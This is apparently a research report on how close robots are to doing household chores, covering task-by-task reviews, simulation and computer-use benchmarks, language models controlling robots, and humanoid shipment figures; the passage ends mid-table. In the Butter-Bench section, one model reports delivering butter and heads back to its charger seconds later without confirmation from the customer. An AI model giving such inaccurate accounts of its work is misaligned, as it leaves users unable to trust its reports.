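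π0.5 also stored little information about what the robot had seen, which made it hard for the robot to keep track of where things were. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence released a memory system for tasks lasting more than ten minutes, and π0.7 uses part of it.

Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *π0.7* (2026), calls the improvement a "step-change in generalization", but also says the model shows only the "first signs" of an ability to recombine skills. The second description seems more accurate. In 2025, the company's robots could do familiar chores in new places. By the spring of 2026, they could do some new short tasks, and longer ones after coaching.

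There is less evidence about how quickly robots are becoming reliable. A robot that succeeds at 60% to 80% of new tasks would have to fail only an eighth to a quarter as often to reach the 95% that Manifold's question requires. Nobody has published success rates for one fixed set of household tasks over several years, so we can't use a trend line to estimate when robots will reach 95%. The range of what robots can do grew quickly, but that doesn't show that the remaining failures will disappear at the same speed. Waymo's history suggests that eliminating them can take much longer.

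Physical Intelligence had listed no successor to π0.7 by 13 October 2026. This isn't a sign of a slowdown, because its main models have come out five to seven months apart since the first in October 2024. On 13 October 2026, it opened a test version of a service that lets other companies run its latest models on their own robots, which may allow more outsiders to check its claims. Customers can also upload their own data and fine-tune the models, so Physical Intelligence evidently expects that some of them will still need to train a robot for the job.

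## What the best robots can do, task by task

Physical Intelligence tests only its own models, whereas Rivière and Denain considered robots from any company in their review for Epoch AI of 10 February 2026. For each of 14 concrete tasks, they looked for the best robot and judged how close it was to doing the job in ordinary use. Only two tasks had reached regular commercial use, and neither was a household chore.

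### How the reviewers chose and rated the tasks

The list has five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three navigation tasks. The reviewers wanted tasks that matter economically, that use skills that would carry over to other work, and that companies had demonstrated often enough for an outsider to judge. Robots of any shape could qualify, including arms, humanoids and drones. Robots that follow a script or a remote operator didn't count, which ruled out most of the machines now working in factories.

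Each task has a written description, and some descriptions are much stricter than others. The furniture robot must build a dressing table it has never trained on and take no more than four times as long as an average person. The laundry robot is allowed to take ten times as long as a person and doesn't have to deal with buttons.

For each task, the reviewers looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, then chose one of five stages:

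- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the job in the real world, within a limited area or range of conditions.
- Production deployment: commercial robots do the job safely and well enough to have proven economic value.

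| Task | Stage | Best evidence in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight | Production deployment | Robots do this in real warehouses. |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Production deployment | Hydrus, a $45,000 submersible, makes inspections at depths of up to 300 metres. |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot deployment | Autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan. |
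| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Wheeled robots, four-legged robots and drones serve small zones in a handful of cities. |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A Figure humanoid did this for an hour with about 95% accuracy, four times slower than a worker. |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Robots fold towels for businesses, and mixed clothes less reliably. |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence's robot does this in unfamiliar homes, often after a failed first try. |
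| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots can plug cables into exposed ports, but none has tried it inside a cramped case. |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Robots have turned keys and laced shoes, with no sign of transfer to other locks or shoes. |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | A humanoid poured water onto leaves and the floor. |
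| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Different robots do different parts of the job. |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | A one-armed robot carried a bag out of a building, but it can't close one. |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing. |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Robots have grilled meat and made a sandwich. |

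The ratings are judgements, and the reviewers weren't entirely consistent. They rated taking a person through a building as a pilot because several robots together covered most of the task, though no single robot could do all of it. No single robot could do all of kitchen cleaning either, but there the reviewers counted this as a reason for a low rating. The difference is partly justified, since airports and hospitals already use the robots that take people through buildings. By the kitchen standard, though, the wheelchairs would probably be rated lower.

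### Picking varied items in a warehouse

Amazon held a contest for warehouse robots in 2015. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot sorted about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could do a harder version of the job at about 400 items an hour with hardly any errors. The next year's winner put away 11 of 12 items but retrieved only 9 of 12 from cluttered shelves, according to its builders' paper, *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). About ten years after the first contest, Amazon's Vulcan robot was doing this work in a real warehouse at close to human speed.

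Rivière and Denain require more than 99% reliability for this task. Their evidence that robots have reached it comes from interviews with roboticists, who put such warehouse systems above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. It isn't a measurement of Vulcan. A robot that handled 5,000 items a day would fail 50 times a day at 99% and five times at 99.9%. Vulcan calls a person when it can't handle an item, so its rate would depend on whether those calls count as failures.

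*Stow* (2025), an Amazon paper on packing items into fabric storage pods, gives a better idea of what goes wrong. Observers labelled the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. An attempt counted as a success only if the item ended up in the right place and nothing fell or got damaged. The robot did well when it put an item into free space, but worse when it had to push against things already in the bin.

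Amazon's Vulcan robot does its full task, largely because Amazon can arrange the warehouse around it and keep people away, but it has little room to move. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, has a similar limit, because an employee has to bring it to the right place before it can start. Stretch seems to be faster than a person and costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000.

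### Folding laundry

A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention. Its success rate was 99.4%, or about five failures. DYNA put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. That is a little hard to reconcile with the count, because 850 napkins in 24 hours is one every 100 seconds, which implies that a person takes about a minute per napkin. Most people are faster than that, though the fold may have been elaborate.

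DYNA's robot also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten paying commercial clients over three months, and 99% passed a quality check. But towels and napkins are flat rectangles, and a family's laundry includes many other shapes. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that cloth has no fixed shape or single correct place to grip, and that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall.

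Success rates fall when the laundry gets more varied. Physical Intelligence reported 95% on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. If those rates held in a home and failures were independent, a robot would get through ten easy items and five hard ones without a mistake only about one time in seven (0.95^10 × 0.75^5 ≈ 14%). The robot was also slow, taking at least ten times as long as a person on jeans and about twenty times as long on an inside-out T-shirt.

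### Cleaning a kitchen

For this task, a robot has to clean up after somebody has cooked, using ordinary cloths, brushes and sprays. It must load and start the dishwasher, clean other items and put them away, and wipe visible debris off the cooking surfaces.

Companies have demonstrated nearly every part of this task. Figure's humanoid loads plates, bowls and glasses into a dishwasher, adds detergent and starts it, working about 40% slower than a person, but it doesn't handle forks and knives. Memo, a wheeled robot from the start-up Sunday, can pick up two utensils with one hand and put wine glasses in a dishwasher, and Sunday says it has cleared tables in rented flats that were new to it. Physical Intelligence's robots have wiped counters, scrubbed a greasy pan and put utensils in drawers.

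However, no robot does all three parts. Rivière and Denain consider the dishwasher and the counters, taken separately, close to "validated in lab", but combining them would make failure more likely. A robot that succeeded at each part 80% of the time would clean the whole kitchen about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 51%).

Kitchens also change in ways the demonstrations don't cover. A nearly full dishwasher requires a different plan from an empty one, and dried sauce takes more scrubbing than fresh sauce. The reviewers found no tests of such changes. They suspect the changes may be harder for a robot to handle than a move to a different kitchen.

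### Cooking a simple meal

The cooking robot must make a salad, a pasta dish and a simple sandwich such as a BLT, including the peeling and chopping. It must then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations each. For example, a robot that can cook spaghetti bolognese should quickly learn to make carbonara.

Zippy, a pair of robotic arms, cooks meat for professional chefs, one of whom has two Michelin stars. It works at about 60% of human speed, which is fast enough, but people peel and cut the ingredients beforehand. Other robots have made an omelette, a peanut butter sandwich and a pan of shrimp. Apart from specialised appliances, no robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had learned a new recipe by building on old ones.

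Cooking mistakes are also harder to undo than laundry mistakes. A robot can refold a shirt but can't fix a burned onion, and a bad enough error could start a fire.

Cooking's low rating is partly due to its strict definition, which requires the robot to learn new recipes from a few examples. The laundry robot doesn't have to learn new folds this way. Rivière and Denain also acknowledge that companies have shown more cooking than furniture assembly, which has the same rating. Without the recipe-learning condition, cooking might have been rated a stage higher, but the condition is sensible for a general-purpose robot because most households eat more than three dishes. Metaculus users gave a competent robot cook a 27% chance of arriving before 2030, which would require rapid progress from a very early stage.

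### Why moving about is easier than handling things

All three navigation tasks were at least in pilot deployment, compared with only one of the 11 other tasks. The main reason is that a robot can usually still navigate when it is slightly wrong about where it is.

A robot 50 cm wide passing through a 90 cm gap between a sofa and a table has 20 cm to spare on each side. An error of 10 cm does no harm, and the robot can correct its course when the next camera image arrives. When the same robot reaches for a glass 7 cm wide with a gripper that opens to 9 cm, it has only 1 cm to spare on each side. If it is 10 cm off, it will either close its gripper on empty air or knock the glass over, and it can't try again if the glass breaks.

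Handling objects also involves contact, which simulators reproduce less well than movement through space. Skills learned in simulation therefore carry over more reliably to real navigation than to handling real objects.

The task descriptions widen the gap somewhat, since the underwater robot, for instance, only has to look at things. A moving robot loses much of its advantage when it needs hands, and the two research robots that the reviewers saw using lifts took at least five times as long as a person. Good navigation alone won't be enough for a household robot, which also needs to use its hands.

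### Transfer and speed

Rivière and Denain found evidence that robots can do household tasks in unfamiliar homes and with unfamiliar objects, but mainly for laundry and tidying. A warehouse robot can be valuable without this ability because its surroundings stay the same, but a robot that can turn only one key in one lock is of little use.

A later experiment by Sunday shows that a video of a robot succeeding in a familiar room can reveal little about how it will perform elsewhere. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) describes giving the same laundry training to several models that had different amounts of general training beforehand. The model with no general training succeeded in 96% of trials under familiar conditions, but in only 14% with unfamiliar rooms and clothes. The model with the most general training succeeded in all 50 trials under each set of conditions.

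The reviewers worry less about speed, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At 40% of a person's speed, it would match an eight-hour shift in that time, but most robots are even slower. Figure's package-sorting humanoid, at a quarter of a worker's speed, would do five hours' worth of a person's work in a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the robot's price.

The argument is stronger in homes, where nobody has to wait for the robot. Sunday's robot averages 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment, so a basket of 15 takes about 35 minutes.

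### The limits of judging from company videos

Most of the evidence for these ratings comes from companies that sell robots or want investors. Some of the videos play at varying speeds, which made it hard for Rivière and Denain to time a robot that puts earphones in their case. They also had to infer the reliability of some robots from customers' continued use, as with the underwater robots, whose makers publish no official figures. Companies that test in private may have better or worse robots than outsiders can tell.

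Choosing the best robot for each task also makes progress towards a general-purpose robot look greater than it is. The table shows what a buyer could get by using a different specialist robot for each job, which doesn't mean that a company can combine all those abilities in one machine.

Robot makers complain about the evidence too. Tony Zhao, chief executive of Sunday, said of robot demonstrations, "It's like apples-to-oranges comparisons," according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). His company wants every developer to state how well a robot performs, over what range of objects and places, and how much extra training or help it needs at each new site. This is a good proposal, though Sunday made it while announcing that its own robot had met the standard.

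### Which ratings have changed since February

Laundry should move up from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment". In February, the reviewers kept it at the lower rating because no company had commercially deployed a robot that handled the full range of basic clothes, and robots had limited ability to handle new kinds of item. Sunday has since largely resolved both objections.

In July, the company Sunday reported that its robot Memo had folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, in homes where it had never trained and the company had collected no data. The clothes ranged from shorts to thick jumpers. A messy fold could still count as a success, but 98.3% of the completed folds, or about 97% of all garments, earned at least four stars out of five.

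Sunday's own staff graded the folds, but they set the rules in advance, had a second person check every grade and published the videos, which is more than most companies do. The percentage also covers a narrow range of laundry. T-shirts made up 40% of the attempts, and there were only 19 blouses. The trials left out socks and underwear, and the results include no towels or sheets, which are both on Epoch AI's list.

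Sunday then put Memo into 20 homes in the autumn of 2026. Over several weeks it folded 1,860 items in 121 jobs without a hardware failure, according to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 4 December 2026). It worked without teleoperation for 99.8% of the time, but the share of jobs done without help could be lower. At the speed measured in July, 1,860 items would take about 72 hours, so people would have controlled the robot for roughly nine minutes in total. The average intervention lasted less than three minutes, which implies at least three interventions, and many more if most lasted only seconds.

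Twenty households from a company's waiting list are a small and probably friendly sample, but they are enough for a pilot, which only requires real use on a limited scale. Weave Robotics' stationary folding robot, Isaac 0, adds some support and is already shipping in California. *家庭用ロボットは、なぜ洗濯物たたみから始まるのか* (中村, 2026) reports that, by August, Weave said its robots had run for over 2,000 hours and were folding more than 450 kg of laundry a week. But they have had more human help than Memo. When orders opened, New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* reported that remote workers had to help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases.

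The French start-up Gobano claims that its robot worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a person's output, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*. This newest towel result doesn't affect the rating, because DYNA had already shown that robots can fold the same flat item all day.

The bedroom rating should stay where it is, despite Figure's September test in 30 unfamiliar homes. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Figure's humanoids succeeded in 237 of 420 blind-graded trials (56%) at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) explains that to tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys, with a minute for each, and that any safety intervention counted as a failure. If the success rate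 for living rooms was also 56%, the robots would have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time (0.96^14 ≈ 56%).

This scoring also makes Figure look worse than it is compared with Sunday. If Sunday had scored whole baskets of 15 garments, its 99.1% would have been about 87%. Even so, a robot that fails at nearly half its chores isn't ready for a pilot without close supervision, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures haven't been independently peer reviewed. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes two humanoids making a bed and hanging up clothes in under two minutes, which is impressively quick, but this is also a company demonstration.

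Package sorting is harder to rate. Infobae reports that Figure's previous model ran a logistics operation by itself for 200 hours, far longer than the one-hour film the reviewers had. That is good evidence of endurance. But the model relied on data from the place where it worked, and a long run would justify a "pilot deployment" rating only if the robot was doing real work for a customer.

Cooking has changed the least. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports that the makers of a robot called Taku said in October that it could chop vegetables. If that is true, Taku does one task that Zippy doesn't, but it would still have to cook the vegetables and learn the next recipe.

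## Agents in simulated worlds and on computers

Virtual agents have no physical bodies, so tests of them show how far software has come without the problems of robot hardware. By the end of 2025, the best could follow simple instructions in games they had never played. In 2026, however, the leading computer-use agents finished only about a fifth of a set of long office jobs, and one of the ten best entries in a contest for simulated household robots finished about a quarter of its chores.

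### Playing unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind built an agent called SIMA 2 to play three-dimensional games much as a person does. It receives the video from the screen and an instruction such as "find a campfire", and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It can't read the game's internal data, so it has to recognise the campfire by sight.

The agent in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) is a small version of Gemini, Google's general AI model. The team trained it further on recordings of people playing games, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear test of success. Without this training, Gemini models succeeded at only 3.2% to 7.0% of the tasks in the training games, even with carefully written prompts.

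In those games, SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to experienced players who had the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without them.

The researchers also tested SIMA 2 on two games that they had kept out of its training, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor did so in two. People new to the games, tested on samples of the tasks, succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The researchers conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player in these games.

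That is a low bar, because it includes only first attempts. The researchers excluded later ones since a person could learn a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks. People also tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas SIMA 2 tended to fail because it explored badly.

SIMA 2 can improve with practice too, though it needs repeated rounds of training. In one test, the researchers had it attempt a fixed set of ASKA tasks, used a Gemini model to grade videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and trained SIMA 2 on the graded attempts without demonstrating the tasks to it. It eventually scored above the pass mark of 50 across the whole set and beat the human examples on some tasks.

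The worlds least familiar to SIMA 2 came from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates a scene from a text description or an image and lets the user move around in it. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research simulators, but it could walk to named places in Genie 3's photorealistic streets and landscapes. The researchers describe examples but give no success rate. The tasks were mostly navigation, which is also easier for real robots than handling objects.

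Games leave out much of what makes chores difficult. A Minecraft player collects a log by walking over it, while a robot has to find a grip, lift the log and keep hold of it. Genie could give developers endless practice worlds, but a robot learning how hard to squeeze a glass needs a simulation with accurate physics as well as convincing images.

### Office work and partial credit

Computer-use agents work on ordinary desktop software, usually by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested them on 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one of these jobs, the agent has to read the company's guide, find receipts in the email and bank accounts, and fill in an old web form. A new email may change the task halfway through, and the agent should ask the user about any inconsistencies.

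Each job has an average of about 27 checkpoints. A job counts as finished only if the agent passes all of them, but the researchers also report a partial score. These are the best results from June 2026 for three agents that could take several actions at a time:

| Agent | Jobs finished | Average partial score | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 20.6% | 54.8% | About $72 |
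| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 18.2% | 48.9% | About $34 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 13.0% | 49.5% | About $26 |

A later partial score of 55% could look like nearly triple the record of 20.6% for finished jobs, even if agents had not improved. The two measures can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 got slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer jobs. One score can't be converted into the other either. An agent with an independent 55% chance of passing each checkpoint would almost never pass 27 in a row, so its failures must be concentrated in some jobs.

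Scores can also differ because agents have different tools. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) could run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, as well as click on the screen. Its developers note that the main official entries typically relied on the screen alone.

The agents mostly clicked and typed correctly, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, or guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the jobs that take people under 45 minutes. None of the agents in that comparison finished any of the jobs that take people over 163 minutes.

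The 20.6% score is probably out of date, since OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Scores on such tests can rise quickly. On the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes, Opus 4.8 had already reached 83.5%. But a household robot will also have to remember instructions and notice when plans change, and in mid-2026 agents were still bad at this even without a body to control.

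### Household chores in simulation

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) introduced 1,000 everyday household activities in a simulator that imitates solid objects, cloth and liquids. Researchers now hold a yearly contest on some of them. The first contest, in 2025, used 50 activities, which took 6.6 minutes on average, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's report. The 2026 contest used 100, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The simulated robot has wheels, two arms and three cameras.

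The main measure is the Q-score, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of a chore's goals that the robot achieves. The organisers prefer the Q-score to a plain success rate because it distinguishes a robot that nearly finished from one that did nothing.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came ninth in 2026. It had a Q-score of 0.446 and completed 27.3% of its attempts. The team measured this itself, because the organisers re-tested only the top entries. Eight entries did better, so 27.3% isn't the limit of what the technology could do.

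Most of the entry was a single vision-language-action model based on π0.5, trained on 200 demonstrations of each chore. On the 50 chores from 2025, the entry achieved a Q-score of 0.371, up from 0.260 for the team's winning entry the year before, despite a shorter time limit. If the score kept rising by the same amount each year, it would be about 0.7 in late 2029. But two scores from one team are a poor basis for a forecast, and a better method could make scores rise much faster.

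Scores from different runs are hard to compare here too. Team Comet, the 2025 runner-up, reported 0.345 on its own validation runs (*Openpi Comet*, 2025), higher than the winning entry's 0.260.

The failures show that small changes to a scene can stop a trained robot from completing a task. The team's Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to 0 in 2026. In seven of the ten test scenes, the bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 cm below its position in every demonstration. Larchenko and colleagues think the lower position contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the robot also scored zero in the other three scenes.

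Another difficulty is that many moments in a chore look alike. A closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot puts the food away, so a model without memory may be unable to determine the next step. The Robot Learning Collective, the group behind the entry, also notes that the training data contain only successful demonstrations. The data therefore don't show how to recover after dropping something, although the 2026 model sometimes picked up a dropped object and carried on.

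On ten chores that the team reviewed in both years, complete successes rose from 20% to 36%. Failures caused by doing things in the wrong order dropped from 13 attempts to 7, and falls from about 7 to 4.5. (The team split an attempt between categories if it failed for several reasons.) Failures of dexterity, such as missing a grasp, went from about 30 to 32. Dexterity may still have improved, because a robot that makes fewer early mistakes reaches more of the difficult grasps. But poor dexterity remained the largest cause of failure, even in a simulator, where a fall breaks nothing and the kitchen is reset before each attempt.

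### A general model that practises first

For 14 chores, Larchenko and colleagues replaced their trained model with GPT-6 Astra, which writes short programs to move the simulated robot. They didn't change the model's weights. Instead, they had it practise each chore before the test:

1. Astra lists the difficult parts of the chore, such as grasps and doors.
2. It tries one part at a time in a training scene. When it keeps failing, it compares its movements with a human demonstration, reloads the scene and tries again.
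3. It writes down the commands that worked.
4. It attempts the whole chore without reloading, then writes instructions for a later copy of itself.

During the test, Astra had its notes and the record of its practice, but it could no longer reload the scene or check which goals it had met. It averaged a Q-score of 0.639 on the 14 chores, compared with 0.108 for the trained model. Astra scored 1.0 on installing smoke detectors, and the trained model scored 0.10.

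The gap partly reflects how the team chose the chores. Astra practised 27 chores, and the team used it on 14 where the trained model was weak and Astra had either done better in trials or using it risked little. Even so, a general model with a few days of practice beat a robot model trained on about 1,950 hours of demonstrations. That would have been hard to predict from Gemini's results of 3.2% to 7.0% in games a year earlier.

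*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also found that Astra, without retraining, matched or beat the best published result on most of 12 benchmark settings. Examples helped it more when they closely covered the test tasks, so its ability to handle tasks unlike those it has seen is still limited.

The BEHAVIOR results also relied on conditions that a real kitchen doesn't offer. The simulation paused while Astra worked out its next move, and an attempt took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time. The simulator may account for some of that delay, but Manifold allows a household robot at most five times as long as a person. The simulated depth camera measured positions to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, far more precisely than a real one could. Earlier practice with a lighter robot base and different cameras did not carry over to the official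 robot, even though both were simulated.

Each attempt also cost tens of dollars. At $20 per attempt, one chore a day would cost $600 a month, more than the $499 that 1X charges for NEO.

### Language models in charge of real robots

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, gave language models control of a small wheeled robot with no arms. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), each model was asked to deliver butter in an office. The model chose from simple commands such as "drive", "take photo", "go to this point on the map" and "send message". The robot's software handled the wheels and avoided obstacles, so the test measured planning and common sense rather than dexterity.

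Each model attempted six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page, without knowing the office's layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
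| Plan a long route in steps of at most 4 metres | 40% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 95% |

With only 30 attempts, the best model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, still far below the people's rate. No model detected that the customer had moved. One sent a message that it had delivered the butter and went back to its charger six seconds later. A version of Gemini that Google trained specially for reasoning about the physical world averaged 27%, worse than the ordinary version.

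These models are more than a year old, and a second set of experiments shows how quickly such results can change. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to the company's AI model, Claude, completed seven of the eight tasks. The other team completed six and took about twice as long on the tasks both teams finished. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously. Claude also failed when working alone, getting stuck trying to connect to the robot.

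Less than a year later, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, could mostly do the programming tasks without human help. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), it attempted them three times while a researcher did little more than plug in the laptop and approve its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 minutes for the team that had not.

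Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there. People could do this with a handheld controller after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the dog's hardware was good enough.

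### Whether software progress carries over to bodies

Ilie and colleagues give the best argument that general progress in AI carries over to robotics. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude at robotics, and they attribute its gains to general scaling. They describe a pattern they have also seen in cybersecurity, in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally the models do most of the work alone. If robotics follows this pattern, each new general model will make existing robots more useful, and progress should be closer to that of software than to that of self-driving cars.

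The opposing reading is that the models have learned to operate machines whose hardest movement problems others had already solved. The robot dog could already walk, and the butter robot could already steer around obstacles. In the BEHAVIOR contest, Astra chose where the gripper should go and a separate controller worked out the joint movements. Ilie and colleagues say their tasks did not involve the more difficult, low-level parts of robot control. When precise movement mattered, Claude lost control of the ball, and Astra had trouble with pouring and sometimes with placing objects.

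A better planner may not help a robot much while its hands are the main problem. Sharrock and colleagues noted in 2025 that Figure used a fairly small language model for high-level decisions, and they took this as a sign that movement, not reasoning, limited demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher. They expect planning to matter more once robots can move well enough to attempt more complicated jobs.

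The opposing reading fits the experiments on real robots better, but it could prove wrong if developers can turn slow planning into fast movement. They might have a general model work through a chore slowly in simulation, then train a faster model on the recordings. Larchenko and colleagues tried the first half of this, using software from *RoboICL* (2026). They turned the trained robot's failures into recovery tasks lasting 15 to 30 seconds, such as picking up a dropped object, and Astra solved every one they tested. They ran out of time before they could train their own model on the results.

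If this works and the skills transfer to a real kitchen, better language models could improve how robots handle objects as well as how they plan. So far, the rapid progress of language models is good evidence that robots will plan well by 2029, but much weaker evidence that they will rarely drop things.

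## Robots in use: shipments, workplaces and homes

Companies shipped between 7,000 and 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, depending on the estimate, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Most went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and centres that record training data. A few thousand went to factories and warehouses, largely for trials, and far fewer seem to have gone to homes to do chores.

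### Why the counts differ

The IFR has the lowest figure for humanoid sales in 2025, at about 7,000. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* covers only humanoids taller than 140 cm sold for professional work other than research and entertainment. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the robot must also look human and operate autonomously in places built for people, though it doesn't need legs. The IFR leaves out consumer robots, so NEO would not count. It also adds up only the sales that suppliers and national associations report, without estimating sales for the rest of the industry.

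Research firms count more kinds of robot. Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, reports Omdia's estimate of roughly 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives about 16,000, and CGTN (2026) reports about 18,000 from IDC. Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) gives Interact Analysis's figure of over 20,000, but that counts robots produced, some of which may not have been shipped. CNMRA cites an alliance of Chinese companies that counted about 20,000 from Chinese makers alone.

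The number of humanoids a company installs can differ considerably from the number it ships. Counterpoint Research credits Tesla with nearly 5% of the humanoids installed in 2025, or just under 800. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* lists Tesla among the makers that shipped 150 to 500 each. Both could be right, since Tesla can install an Optimus in its own factory without delivering it to a buyer.

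Size explains some of the gap between the IFR's count and the others, but the counts of full-size robots also seem to disagree. RoboticsTomorrow's *AGIBOT Tops IDC Robot Ranking in Five Major Application Scenarios* (2026) reports that AgiBot, a Shanghai company, delivered 5,200 humanoids in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size. No other maker delivered more full-size humanoids. To reach the IFR's 7,000, at least five other companies would have had to sell nearly as many full-size robots as AgiBot did. That seems unlikely, so IDC and the IFR probably mean different things by "full-size".

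Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 also disagree. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives the lowest total, from Smart Analytics Global, a research firm in California. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a higher one, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) summarises the highest, from IDC. The last column of the table below shows each total without the two biggest makers' shipments.

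| Counted by | All makers | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | About 5,300 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 | About 11,400 |

IDC has the highest total but the lowest figure for Unitree. It counts about twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other two firms do, perhaps because it includes models that they leave out. All three firms' figures are also estimates. When IDC ranked Unitree behind AgiBot for 2025, Unitree replied the same day that it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids, which would have put it first.

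*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Global Times, 2026) reports a much higher count from a Chinese industry committee, which claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 40,000 humanoids in those six months. That is hard to reconcile with the research firms' figures unless the committee counts something else, such as orders or small educational robots.

IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000. AgiBot's own records roughly fit these figures. Its shipments from January 2025 to September 2026 add up to about 19,500, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that the company had built 20,000 robots by September. But AgiBot's records aren't an independent check, because research firms probably rely on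 what makers tell them.

These totals are small compared with those for industrial robots. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and 603,000 in 2025, bringing the number in operation to about 5.08 million, according to Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*. The IFR's 7,000 humanoids equal about 1% of the industrial robots installed that year. If the third-quarter pace continued for a full year, companies would ship about 64,000 humanoids, or roughly a tenth of the industrial figure. However, companies put nearly all the industrial robots to use but only a minority of the humanoids.

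### What the shipped robots do

Counterpoint Research divides the shipments of early 2026 by use. The numbers of robots are approximate and follow from its total of 22,000.

| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
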